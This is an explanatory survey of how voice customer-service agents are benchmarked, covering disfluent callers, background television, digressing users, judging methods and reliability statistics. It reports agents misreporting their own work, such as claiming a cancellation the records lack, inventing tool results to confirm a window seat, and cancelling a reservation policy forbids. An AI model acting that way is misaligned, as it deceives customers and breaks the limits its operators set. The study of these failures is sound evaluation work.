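The EVA-Bench software can also imitate a poor internet connection by compressing the voice, dropping packets and varying the volume. The EVA-Bench experiment did not use this option, and the τ-Voice ablation tests simulated lost audio only together with noise, so neither study shows how a bad connection alone affects performance.

All these calls were in English. ServiceNow, which developed EVA-Bench, published its first multilingual results on December 2, 2026, in *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual: What English Scores Don't Tell You* (Bogavelli, 2026). A ranking in English may not hold in other languages, because a pipeline's recogniser may have been trained on far less speech in another language, and callers in different languages spell names and read out numbers differently.

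### Recorded human hesitation

Simulated callers tend to speak too smoothly. Bogavelli and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may hesitate less than real people. They also created a forgetful caller who reads out a code as "A E 2 B" and then changes it to "A F 2 B", but did not include this caller in the experiment with accents and noise.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, published in April 2026, uses recordings of real people. Twelve speakers, including non-native speakers from Korean and Russian backgrounds, made 100 recordings. Each speaker was given a situation and made the request in their own words. Nearly all the recordings were made with an ordinary built-in microphone. Each one continues with 30 seconds of background sound from the same room, because real calls don't suddenly switch to digital silence.

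The researchers labelled five kinds of disfluency, or break in the flow of speech:

- fillers, such as "um"
- pauses in the middle of a request
- hesitations, which combine fillers with repeated words
- false starts, in which the speaker drops one request and begins another
- self-corrections, in which the speaker changes a detail

Many requests need a chain of tool calls. To book a ticket, for example, the agent must search for flights and then use the flight number from the results. An agent passes a recording only if it makes exactly the expected calls, each with the right details. The table gives the percentage of recordings passed.

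| Agent | All | Fillers | Pauses | Hesitations | False starts | Self-corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Realtime 1.5 | 60 | 62 | 56 | 70 | 67 | 59 |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54 | 59 | 50 | 60 | 58 | 35 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49 | 62 | 44 | 60 | 42 | 47 |
| Pipeline (Whisper, GPT-4o) | 45 | 45 | 44 | 60 | 50 | 18 |
| Grok | 43 | 48 | 33 | 50 | 58 | 29 |
| Ultravox 0.7 | 41 | 41 | 33 | 50 | 25 | 35 |

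Self-corrections were the weakest category for three of the six agents, and the pipeline did particularly badly. These percentages come from small samples. The self-correction scores are all consistent with a total of 17 recordings, although 21 scenarios contain a self-correction, perhaps because the researchers counted each recording in only one category. If the total was 17, the pipeline passed 3 and GPT-Realtime passed 10.

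The table also cannot show how much the hesitations themselves lowered the scores. The speakers did not record the same requests fluently for comparison, and the requests vary widely in difficulty. GPT-Realtime passed 96% of the finance requests and 31% of the housing requests. A column with a few more housing requests would have lower scores regardless of how the speaker hesitated.

In one recording of a self-correction, the speaker asks about a flight to Rome on June 1, then changes the city to Milan and the date to June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for Rome, starting 2.27 seconds before the speaker finished. The pipeline also used Rome, which the researchers attribute to Whisper finalising its transcript before the correction. Ultravox found the right city but talked over the speaker, offering to update a passport number. Only GPT-Realtime got everything right.

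Starting early helps when the speaker does not change the request. In another recording, a speaker fluently asks to convert $1,000 into euros, change the account that pays a credit card, and check the card's benefits. Both Gemini Live 3.1 and GPT-Realtime answered correctly, in 3.9 and 9.2 seconds respectively. Across the whole test, GPT-Realtime called a tool before the speaker had finished in 11% of cases and Grok in 42%, which fits their results on self-corrections. A company could get some of the speed without most of the risk by letting the agent look things up early but making it wait before it changes a record, since an early search for Rome wastes a moment but an early booking may cost the customer the price of a ticket.

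Recordings cannot react, so an agent that asks "Was that Milan?" gets no reply, even though asking might be the best thing to do on a real call. The tools also return results instantly and never fail.

Gemini Live 3.1 gave 22 silent responses. In 86% of them the agent had called tools and then said nothing, and in three it had done everything correctly. Almost half of the hard requests produced silence, while none of the easy ones did. These silences would matter more on a real call, because a customer who asks for an exchange and hears nothing will probably ask again, and the agent may then submit a second exchange.

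## Side speech and unrelated questions

Even an agent that hears every word correctly has to work out whether speech is addressed to it. If it picks up a newsreader on the caller's television, or the caller telling her child to wait, it should carry on as if it had heard nothing. But a caller who asks for sightseeing tips while booking a train is talking to the agent, so it should answer in a sentence, or say that it can't help with that, and return to the booking.

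### A television in the background

Meyer and colleagues tested the effect of a background television in VAmoS Energy, their electricity-company benchmark. They mixed street noise, café chatter or television speech into the caller's audio, or added no background. The television was a recording of a technology news show with periodic gaps. The background rotated between the three runs of each call, and all fourteen systems got the same combinations. Each background was therefore tested on largely the same calls, which makes this comparison much fairer than the one between calls with different numbers of requests.

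| Background | Calls completed, all systems (September 2026) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

The software scaled every recording to the same average energy, 0.3% of a reference level for speech, so loudness does not explain the differences. If the caller spoke at the reference level, her voice would have about 333 times the power of the television, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 25 dB. Meyer and colleagues point out that their setting does not fix the ratio from moment to moment. Still, this average suggests that the television was fairly quiet, and street noise with the same energy did no measurable harm. Completion fell as the background became more like one person talking, from the blurred voices of a café to the single clear voice of a newsreader.

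In the call records, agents treat the broadcast as the caller's speech, answer it, or cancel their own replies. The cancelled replies probably come from the voice activity detector, which many voice agents use to detect whether someone is speaking. If it detects speech while the agent is talking, the software treats this as an interruption by the caller and stops the reply. A simple detector reacts to speech no matter who is speaking, so a newsreader who resumes after a gap can cut the agent off.

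Some of the failures may have occurred because Meyer and colleagues ran OpenAI's two Realtime models without noise reduction and switched off Vapi's. But nine of the fourteen systems completed fewer than 5% of their television calls, so these three cannot account for most of the failures. Noise reduction is also usually designed to preserve speech, so it might not remove the newsreader's voice. Grok Voice and GPT-Live kept the highest completion rates with the television on.

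τ-Voice gives a milder picture. Ray and colleagues use four background recordings, one of television news, one of people talking and two of streets, and they play them louder than Meyer and colleagues do. Yet adding all their noise lowered completion by only 4 points on average. If the software chose the four recordings equally often, and the television did as much damage as in VAmoS Energy, it alone would have cost about 11 points. The agents and their settings differ between the two benchmarks, and a voice that keeps stopping and starting may be harder to ignore than a continuous one. The figure of 8.6% therefore describes one recording and one set of agents. It is a strong reason for a company to test its own agent with a television on, but a poor estimate of what the company will find.

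### Selectivity and responsiveness

VAmoS Energy shows how often a television ruins a call. Ray and colleagues directly measure something it doesn't, which is how often an agent reacts to a particular sound. Their caller sometimes coughs, sneezes, sniffs or says something like "I'm on the phone" to another person. These sounds occur at random, on average 0.7 times a minute, or about twice in a three-minute call. Backchannels such as "mm-hmm" occur separately.

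Selectivity is the average of three percentages:

selectivity = (S_BC + S_VT + S_ND) / 3

S_BC is the share of backchannels that the agent correctly ignores. S_VT is the same share for coughs and similar noises, and S_ND for remarks to other people. The agent fails if it is speaking and stops within one second of the sound, or if it is silent and starts to speak within two seconds of a cough or a remark.

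The table gives the results, in per cent, for calls with noise, accents and interruptions. The agents are GPT Realtime 1.5, Grok Voice Agent and Gemini Live 2.5 Flash Native Audio, in versions from December 2025 to February 2026. Responsiveness is the average of the share of turns answered and the yield rate, both from the earlier table on interruptions. The interruption rate is how often the agent talks over the caller per 100 caller turns, so it can exceed 100%.

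| | OpenAI | xAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backchannels ignored | 2 | 93 | 85 |
| Coughs and sneezes ignored | 5 | 58 | 34 |
| Remarks to others ignored | 10 | 21 | 45 |
| Selectivity | 6 | 57 | 54 |
| Responsiveness | 100 | 83 | 69 |
| Interruption rate | 14 | 84 | 21 |

One sentence in the March 2026 preprint lists Google as having the lowest interruption rate, but both results tables show OpenAI with the lowest, at 14%, so the sentence is probably a mistake.

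Neither selectivity nor responsiveness means much alone. An agent that never spoke would have perfect selectivity and no responsiveness, and OpenAI's agent is close to the opposite extreme. xAI's agent has the best selectivity but talks over the caller almost once per turn. In clean calls, this rate was lower for xAI (44%), Google (7%) and OpenAI (1%).

None of the three agents shows much sign of distinguishing real interruptions from remarks the caller makes to someone else, though the comparison is rough because the two measures use different time limits. Google's agent stopped for 56% of interruptions and reacted to 55% of side remarks. The figures are 75% and 79% for xAI's agent, and 100% and 90% for OpenAI's. Google's agent ignored 45% of side remarks, but this may be more because it stops less often in general than because it recognises them. xAI's agent reacted to only 7% of backchannels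 such as "mm-hmm" and Google's to 15%, far below their rates for interruptions, so these two agents do distinguish backchannels from attempts to take the floor.

The test of remarks is also harsher than it should be. Besides "I'm on the phone", the caller's remarks include "Hold on a second" and the "Give me a moment" that misled Mei Patel's agent. People also say these last two to agents. A caller who says "Hold on a second" to her child will probably be glad if the agent pauses, but Ray and colleagues count the pause as an error. A remark that includes a name, such as "Tom, turn that down", would make a fairer test.

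In a later update, Ray and colleagues report that the best overall task completion on τ-Voice had risen from 38% in the March paper to 67% by April 2026, with xAI's grok-voice-think-fast-1.0. They give no new selectivity figures, so it is unclear whether xAI's newer agent also talks over callers less.

When OpenAI released GPT-Live 1 to developers in September 2026, it reported that the model scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench, which measures more than side speech. OpenAI also tested how the model reacts to background speech and to remarks meant for another person, and says it handles background noise better. The television calls in VAmoS Energy, which come from testers outside the company, support that claim.

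### Callers who wander off the subject

Learning to ignore a television in the background does not teach an agent how to respond to a talkative customer. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with simulated customers who talk about unrelated things, lose patience, ask for services the agent cannot provide, or send incomplete messages. The study uses only text.

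Shim and colleagues start with a cooperative customer like the one in τ-bench, played by GPT-4.1-mini, and divide its goal into separate pieces of information. A tracker records which pieces the customer has conveyed. If the customer tries to end the conversation too early, the tracker makes sure it conveys the rest first. Another check keeps the customer from leaving while the agent still has to act or is waiting for confirmation. They also rerun any conversation in which the customer never conveyed something essential, so an agent can't fail merely because a rambling customer forgot to mention the date.

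To make a customer digress, the software picks a random personality from a large collection, and a language model writes a remark to suit it. The remark may ask a factual question, ask for an opinion, give an opinion or make a plain statement. The software then merges it with what the customer was going to say about the task. For example, a customer booking a train might also ask which place to visit first. If the agent ignores the digression, the customer complains in the next message, sometimes in place of what they would have said about the booking.

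Shim and colleagues tested five language models on 157 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench, running each task four times. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| Model | Cooperative | Digressing | Impatient | Unavailable services | Incomplete messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 41.7 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 36.8 | 39.3 |
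| Qwen3-30B | 27.9 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.8 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 18.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

Digressions lowered success the most for every model in the table. A second test used 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, a collection of written dialogues about travel and restaurants. Across both tests, digressions lowered success by an average of 29.1% relative to cooperative customers, compared with about 18% for incomplete messages, 12% for unavailable services and 11% for impatience. These are relative falls, so GPT-4.1-mini's drop of 6 percentage points from digressions on the τ-bench tasks counts as 13%.

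When customers digressed, the agents more often failed to book anything in MultiWOZ or left out a necessary tool call in τ-bench. The usual problem was therefore an unfinished task, as in Mei Patel's jigsaw exchange.

Some of the harm comes from the test's limit of 30 steps, because each complaint from an ignored customer uses some of them up. GPT-4.1-nano provoked the most complaints and often ran out of steps. Shim and colleagues checked that 30 steps were enough for every type of customer, but a slow agent on a real call would not necessarily fail at that point. The call would last longer, which costs the company money and may drive the customer away.

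The shop's rules, which Ray and colleagues reproduce in full, also forbid the agent to give subjective recommendations or any information that did not come from its tools or the customer. If a customer asks where to go on holiday, the agent should therefore give a friendly refusal. The simulated customer should accept this, because it complains only when the agent fails to address the digression. However, another language model judges whether the agent has addressed it, and could wrongly classify a brief refusal as a failure to do so.

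Digressions may be harder to handle in speech. Shim and colleagues' customer puts the digression and the request into one message, so the agent sees both before it replies. A caller might ask about sightseeing, pause, and only then give the number of passengers. An agent that mistakes the pause for the end of her turn will start answering the sightseeing question and talk over the number it needs.

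On IHBench, most of the closed voice models dealt correctly with at least three-quarters of the unrelated interruptions. But IHBench scores only the next response. An agent could reply well and still forget part of the task five minutes later, and Shim and colleagues' results suggest that this happens.

### Requests the agent can't meet and messages that break off

A request that the agent cannot fulfil is similar to an unrelated question, since the agent should say no and continue. A language model creates customers who make such requests by adding three impossible ones to the customer's goal, such as a window seat on a train when the booking tool has no seat option. In the MultiWOZ test, several models responded by repeatedly looking up the same tool descriptions. Qwen3-235B did this less but more often invented the results of tool calls it had not made, and its success rate fell from 78%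 to 62%. Falsely confirming a window seat is worse for the customer than refusing, because she won't learn that she doesn't have one until she is on the train.

Incomplete messages are either very short, like "Book train, 2", or cut off in the middle, like "I want to res". The tracker marks whatever was cut off as unsent, so the customer supplies it later. A voice agent that answers during a pause gets a similar incomplete request, but the agent caused the break.

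*MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) tests pipeline voice agents with difficult callers who leave out key details, use vague language and give inconsistent account or order numbers. According to the language models that judged the conversations, the agents nearly always asked for clarification when they needed it, but they also often asked when they already had enough information. On the telephone, each unnecessary question adds a turn that a cough or a television can disrupt.

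Training with awkward customers seems to help. Shim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on successful conversations with cooperative customers. It then completed 92% of the MultiWOZ bookings for cooperative customers, but only 61% when customers also asked for unavailable services. Adding all four kinds of awkward customer to the training raised the 61% to 86%. Success with digressing customers rose less, from 83% to 87%.

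### Impatient and angry callers

In Shim and colleagues' study, impatient customers may lose their temper when the agent reports a failure, or when they have supplied everything and the agent still hasn't finished. Each such event makes an outburst more likely, and after the first outburst the customer stays cynical for the rest of the conversation. The agents apologized much more often to these customers, which used up steps, delayed the task and could provoke the customer again. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on τ-bench barely changed, at 45.1% compared with 45.5% for cooperative customers. But it fell to 33.8% when customers were both impatient and prone to digress, compared with 39.5% for digressions alone.

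*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (2025), another text study, varies the customer's traits as well as the task. Its benchmark adds telehealth to the airline, retail and telecommunications tasks from τ²-bench.

In the spoken calls of VAmoS Energy, the agents completed 30.4% of the calls with angry callers and 27.8% of those with calm callers. The two groups had different tasks, and the angry callers may have had easier ones, so this difference does not show that anger helps.

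The results for individual systems are inconclusive. Grok Voice completed 50% of angry calls and 39% of calm ones, while GPT-Live completed 34% and 44%. Of the fourteen systems, eight did better with angry callers, five did worse and one did equally well. Each system had at most 150 calls per group, so a ten-point gap could be partly due to chance. Running every task with both a calm and an angry caller would show whether the caller's anger affects completion, and because the callers are programs, this would require little beyond the additional calls.

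Agents transferred 7.6% of angry callers and 4.1% of calm ones to a human, although no task required a transfer and Meyer and colleagues had not told the angry callers to ask for one. Differences between the tasks could also explain this gap. If they don't, some agents may be transferring callers they could have helped.

An agent may also fail to notice that a caller is angry unless the caller says so. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four voice systems on calls where tone of voice mattered as much as the words. All four acted on the words. They ended calls with crying people who insisted that nothing was wrong, and approved wire transfers that callers authorised in frightened voices. Two of the four, GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, were also tested in VAmoS Energy, where each system's completion rates for angry and calm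 callers were within about a point of each other. This is consistent with tone making no difference to them, but the two groups of callers had different tasks, which could be hiding an effect.

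## Deciding whether a call succeeded

Mei Patel thanked the agent and hung up, although it had made only one of the four changes she needed. A tester who relied on her thanks would count the call as a success, but checking the shop's records would show that it failed. The choice of evidence can change an agent's score by tens of percentage points.

### Comparing the final records

Yao and colleagues score each task in τ-bench by multiplying two numbers, each of which is 0 or 1:

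r = r_action × r_output

The first score is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one. The second score is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. Mei Davis wanted to hear what she could save in both ways, so the agent must give her the figures 54.04 and 41.64. EVA-Bench compares databases by their hashes, which are short codes that change if any record changes. An agent that makes every correct change and one extra change scores zero.

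This comparison is fast, but it ignores how the agent reached the result. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit agreement and still score 1. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of τ²-bench's airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the agents' changes to records broke the policy even though the final records were right.

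An agent can also pass some tasks by doing nothing, because the correct response is to refuse the request and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that ends every conversation immediately scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its shop tasks. An agent that scores 40% on the airline tasks would therefore score only slightly higher than one that does nothing.

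The reference answer or the scoring program may be wrong. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public benchmarks that test decisions under written rules. In one, the tax instructions require a negative amount to be entered as zero, but the program that produced the reference answers skipped this step. One reference answer was a refund of $387 when the rules gave a tax bill of $703, so an agent that followed the rules failed. Restoring the step changed 27 of 300 reference answers. Another benchmark's scoring program deleted decimal points, which turned $259,487.13 into almost $26 million. Correcting this error raised the acceptance rate of three models by more than 80 percentage points each, with no change to their answers.

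### Checking the actions

A record of tool calls shows what the agent did along the way, including any changes it later reversed. Im tested a very simple check of tool calls on 2,160 text conversations from τ²-bench. The check covers only whether the task called for a change to the records and whether the agent made one.

In one conversation, an airline customer asks to cancel a reservation that policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The simple check marks this conversation as a failure, while a language model that reads the transcript marks it as a success.

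Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 forbidden changes. The simple check necessarily caught all 11, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the benchmark expected no change. The labellers found 53 conversations in which the agent's decision about changing the records was wrong in some way, and the check caught only 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent was supposed to make a change and did, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

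VAmoS Energy's stricter check, which covers values and order, avoids most of those misses. But even a perfect record of actions cannot show whether the agent read out the wrong balance or revealed private information.

### Asking a language model to read the transcript

A company usually has no list of correct results for its live calls, so it may ask a language model to decide from the transcript whether a call succeeded. Im had GPT-4.1 mini judge every conversation twice, giving it the messages and tool calls but not the policy. The model repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the comparison of final records on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that failed the comparison.

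The model still passed all 11 forbidden changes when given the policy. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of them without the policy and none with it. But with the policy it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the labellers considered fully correct, so it had become stricter without becoming much better at telling good conversations from bad ones.

Judging policy compliance is hard for people too. Im's two labellers agreed on it 74% of the time after discussing their criteria, but they would often have agreed by chance because both marked most conversations as compliant. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

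κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The labellers' kappa was only 0.31, which implies that p_e was about 63%.

A language model judges calls better when it is asked narrower questions. In VAmoS Energy, Meyer and colleagues give the model a list of facts to check, such as whether the agent stated a certain payment before the caller agreed to it. Each check specifies the value, how far it may differ and which part of the conversation counts. A language model can recognise both "sixty-five fifty-two" and "sixty-five dollars and fifty-two cents", whereas their earlier checking program sometimes mistook a postal code for a quantity. The language model and the program gave the same verdict on 76 of 88 calls with general written criteria, and on 85 with explicit checks and matching evidence.

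GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the program on 737 of 744 individual checks (99.1%), and GPT-5.6 Luna agreed on 736. Meyer and colleagues reviewed the 15 disagreements and found that the language model was right in seven and the program in eight, so neither can be treated as the correct answer when judging the other.

The program and the model can also make the same mistake, so the 99.1% doesn't measure accuracy. If the call record is missing a tool result, for instance, both may conclude that the agent never made a payment. Many of the checks are also easy. In 97 of them, the only question is whether the agent used an account tool before verifying the caller, which is clear from the log. Agreement on whole calls was lower, at 96.6%, because a single wrong check can reverse the verdict on a call.

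Meyer and colleagues therefore audited some verdicts from their main run, using the services' own records as additional evidence. They found no errors in a sample of 72 calls, half passes and half failures, but even if that sample had been random, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%. Among 116 calls they chose for suspected errors in the verdicts, they found 43 wrongly failed and one wrongly passed. The overall error rate cannot be estimated from calls chosen this way, but the mistakes seem to count mostly against the agents.

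Bogavelli and colleagues compared EVA-Bench's automatic judges with human linguists. Across four measures, the judges agreed with the linguists at a kappa of 0.78 to 0.85, while two linguists agreed with each other at 0.74 to 0.83. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of the language model inside pipeline agents, sets a demanding standard for such a comparison, requiring people to label the same calls without knowing which model produced them and to cover every language in the test.

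### Checking words and actions together

*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, July 2026) tested eleven voice agents in the role of Riley, who handles credit-card calls for a fictional bank. Each agent went through 100 scenarios three times, for a total of 3,300 calls. Completion rates ranged from 43.0% to 71.0%. A language model reads the conversation, the tool calls and the results together, so it can check, for example, that the agent froze a card before ordering a replacement and then told the caller the truth about it.

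A transcript alone can make a failed call look successful. In one call, the agent tells the caller that it has cancelled a pending replacement and ordered a new one, but the record contains the new order and no cancellation. Meyer and colleagues found at least 27 such contradictions among 1,290 failed criteria, across ten of the eleven agents. That is about 2% of the failures, but they counted only cases in which the judge's explanation mentioned the contradiction.

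An agent could also fail a call because of what it said, even if it left the records correct, and comparing databases would not detect this. When callers failed verification and tried to find out which detail was wrong, agents passed only 13 of 33 calls. They often refused to change anything but told the caller which detail did not match, which would help an impostor on the next attempt.

VAmoS Energy shows how much both kinds of evidence matter. Its three assertions cover access before verification, changes to the account, and everything else the agent had to say or confirm. Agents kept the verification rule in 99.0% of graded calls but made the right account changes in only 54.8%. In 44.4% of graded calls, the agent kept the rule but got the account changes wrong. An agent that does nothing also keeps the rule, because it never accesses the account, so the 99.0% is a poor measure of how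 many callers the agents verified.

In the published results, agents passed both the access and account assertions in about 55% of graded calls, but passed all three assertions in only about 30%. The difference, roughly a quarter of calls, is an estimate of how often an agent changed the account correctly but still failed because it left out a figure, misstated a limit or skipped a confirmation. Checking only the final account would have given a score almost twice as high.

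### Listening to the call

A transcript does not record a five-second silence, and it may show the right confirmation code when the agent pronounced a wrong one. *Inquesto Score* (Baali and Raj, 2026) measures timing from the audio and rates each kind of failure from 1 (cosmetic) to 5 (critical). A call succeeds only if the agent achieves the caller's goal without a failure rated 3 or higher. The paper assigns a 3 to a reply that comes more than three seconds after the caller stops speaking, and a 4 when the agent says it has done something but never made the required tool call.

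Baali and Raj ran 306 calls with each of 13 versions of a billing agent. One-third of the failures were due only to timing, and scores based on the transcript alone would have been 24 points higher on average. The version with Claude Haiku 4.5 would have had the highest transcript-only score, 66, but it scored 26 because most of its calls contained a reply that took longer than three seconds.

Those low scores partly reflect the test setup and scoring rules. Haiku and the other hosted models ran through an institution's gateway, and its delay counted against them. The scoring also treated a slow reply as a failed call. If only failures rated 4 or higher counted, scores would rise by an average of 24.5 points. Customers differ in whether they would hang up after four seconds of silence, so each company needs to decide how serious a delay is.

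An agent's settings also affect its score. Baali and Raj raised one agent's score from 24 to 45 without changing its language model, by making it wait for 1.1 seconds of silence instead of 0.4 before treating the caller's turn as finished.

Bogavelli and colleagues also use a model that accepts audio to check whether the agent pronounced names, codes, dates and amounts correctly. Most agents scored above 0.95 out of 1 on average, and the remaining errors mainly affected codes made of letters and digits.

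### Asking the caller

The simulated callers in VAmoS Energy considered 2,072 calls successful, but 1,122 of these (54.2%) had failed the assertions. A caller who hears "your payment is recorded" cannot see whether the agent recorded it, or for the right amount. Other callers may have got what they wanted from an agent that skipped a required step. Their approval was still somewhat informative, because about 70% of all graded calls failed.

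People who only read a conversation can be misled in the same way. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) asked three people to rate 150 text conversations from τ²-bench. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations that the panel found satisfying and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so the ratings did not help separate successes from failures. On another set, a language-model judge given the goal and the tool calls did better. The agent had failed in 20.0% of the conversations the judge accepted, compared with 40.2% in that whole set.

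Users are less likely to mistake a failed task for a success when they are shown the result. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate websites for simulated users. The users first believed that 56% of 800 failed tasks were done, but only 27% after a check of the website's actual state. A customer on the telephone usually can't make that check during the call, and may discover the mistake only when the next bill arrives. Satisfaction is worth measuring, but separately from whether the call succeeded.

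### EVA-Bench's scores for accuracy and experience

EVA-Bench, published in May 2026, reports two scores. EVA-A covers accuracy and EVA-X covers the caller's experience. Each is the percentage of calls that meet three requirements at once:

| Score | Requirements for each call |
| --- | --- |
| EVA-A | Final database exactly right; faithfulness at least 0.5; speech fidelity at least 0.95 |
| EVA-X | Turn-taking at least 0.8; conversation progression at least 0.5; conciseness at least 0.5 |

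Faithfulness measures whether the agent kept to its policy, the tool results and what the caller said. Speech fidelity measures whether it said names and codes correctly. Bogavelli and colleagues require the agent to pass on task completion, faithfulness and speech fidelity, because an average could hide a serious failure. An agent with perfect faithfulness and speech fidelity would average two-thirds even if it booked the wrong flight. Turn-taking covers interruptions and delays, conversation progression measures whether the agent moved towards a solution without repeating itself, and conciseness measures whether its replies were short enough to follow by ear.

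These are the results for seven of the twelve agents in clean calls, in per cent:

| Agent | Database right | EVA-A | EVA-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 | 61 | 50 | 1 |
| Scribe + Gemini 3 Flash | 74 | 49 | 2 |
| GPT-Realtime 1.5 | 74 | 47 | 57 |
| Parakeet + Gemma 4 31B | 64 | 40 | 1 |
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4-mini | 47 | 21 | 11 |
| Cohere + Gemma 4 26B | 34 | 21 | 21 |
| Whisper + Qwen3.5 27B | 42 | 21 | 27 |

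GPT-Realtime 1.5 left the database in the correct final state much more often than the GPT-5.4 pipeline, but it scored slightly lower on EVA-A. Its average faithfulness was 0.36, compared with 0.75 for the pipeline. A company that checked only the final records would choose GPT-Realtime 1.5, even though it is more likely to misstate a fee or break a rule during a call.

The more accurate pipelines tended to score worse on experience. The three most accurate took more than five seconds on average to reply when they had to use a tool, and at most 2% of their calls passed EVA-X. The two with the best experience scores replied in under 2.7 seconds but passed EVA-A in only 21% of calls. Across all seven pipelines, the two scores correlate at about −0.7, although one pipeline, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, did badly on both.

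GPT-Realtime 1.5 is near the top on both measures, so the conflict is not inevitable, but no agent reached 50% on both. The accurate pipelines' near-zero EVA-X scores are almost entirely due to delay, so they exaggerate how bad these agents are to talk to. The pipelines' replies were concise and moved the conversation forward well, but were too slow to reach 0.8 on turn-taking.

### Success once and success every time

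An agent may pass a scenario today and fail it tomorrow, because both its wording and the caller's vary. If an agent succeeds with probability p in each independent run of a task, then over k runs

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For a task that the agent passes 70% of the time, three runs give a pass@3 of 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and a pass^3 of 0.7³, or 34.3%. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where a developer can generate several solutions and keep one that passes the tests. A caller has only one conversation, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service, where a company needs the same request to succeed for every customer.

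Testers do not know p. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, they can look at every possible group of k runs and count how many groups contain only successes, or at least one:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so ten runs contain C(10, 3) = 120 groups of three. If seven of the ten runs succeed, 35 of these groups contain only successes, which gives a pass^3 of 35/120, or 29.2%. Since 119 groups contain at least one success, pass@3 is 99.2%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows that the estimate of pass@k is right on average over repeated tests.

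Bogavelli and colleagues estimate pass^k by raising the observed success rate to the power k, which gives too high a result on average. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, this method gives a pass^5 of 33%, whereas counting directly gives zero because one run failed. Comparing pass^k figures from different benchmarks is therefore risky unless the benchmarks calculate them the same way.

Testers calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, so the score also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of all runs. If it has a 70% chance of success on every task, its pass^3 is 34.3%. If it always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^3 is 70%, and the company can send the kinds of requests it fails on straight to a person.

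In EVA-Bench, the GPT-5.4 pipeline passed EVA-A at least once in five runs for 81% of scenarios, but its pass^5 was only 22%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 text-based business tasks 20 times each and found a wider gap for Kimi-K3, with a pass@20 of 94% and a pass^20 of 18%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success (58%) but second by pass^20 (47%). Its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks, because an agent with a 58% chance on every task would almost never succeed 20 times in a row.

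### Repeat runs and rankings

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises the common practice of basing an average success rate on a single run. VAmoS Energy ran every call three times, and its median system passed some runs and failed others on 45 of the 100 tasks. The background sound also changed between runs, and an agent that handles a quiet call may fail the same call with a television on, so these mixed results don't measure the agent's inconsistency alone.

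Overall scores varied much less than results on individual tasks, because lucky and unlucky calls partly cancel out. The median system's completion rate had a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points across the three repeats. In EVA-Bench, scores varied more between conversations than between repeated judgements of the same conversation. New calls are therefore a better first use of a tester's extra budget than judging old calls again.

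Meyer and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for each system in VAmoS Energy. If testers repeated such a test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the system's true rate. Four of them show why rankings need care:

| System | Completion | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok Voice | 44.7% | 38.8–50.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 40.1% | 34.6–45.9% |
| GPT-Live 1 | 39.2% | 33.5–45.3% |
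| GPT Realtime 2 | 33.6% | 28.2–39.5% |

The intervals for Grok Voice and Gemini overlap widely. By a simple calculation, the difference between them could be anywhere from 4 points in Gemini's favour to 13 in Grok's, so the test does not establish which is better, or that they are equal.

Two systems can differ in performance even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for Grok Voice and GPT Realtime 2 also overlap slightly, but the same calculation gives Grok a lead of 3 to 19 points, because Grok is unlikely to be at the bottom of its interval while GPT Realtime 2 is at the top of its own. This calculation treats all calls as independent, although three attempts at the same task are related. Since every system had the same tasks, comparing two systems task by task would be better.

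The error bars in VAmoS Bench are easy to misread because they show one standard error across three runs. With only three runs, a 95% interval would be about 4.3 times as long. Pipecat, LiveKit and Vapi scored 71.0%, 70.3% and 69.3%, and Meyer and colleagues warn against treating this order as a settled ranking.

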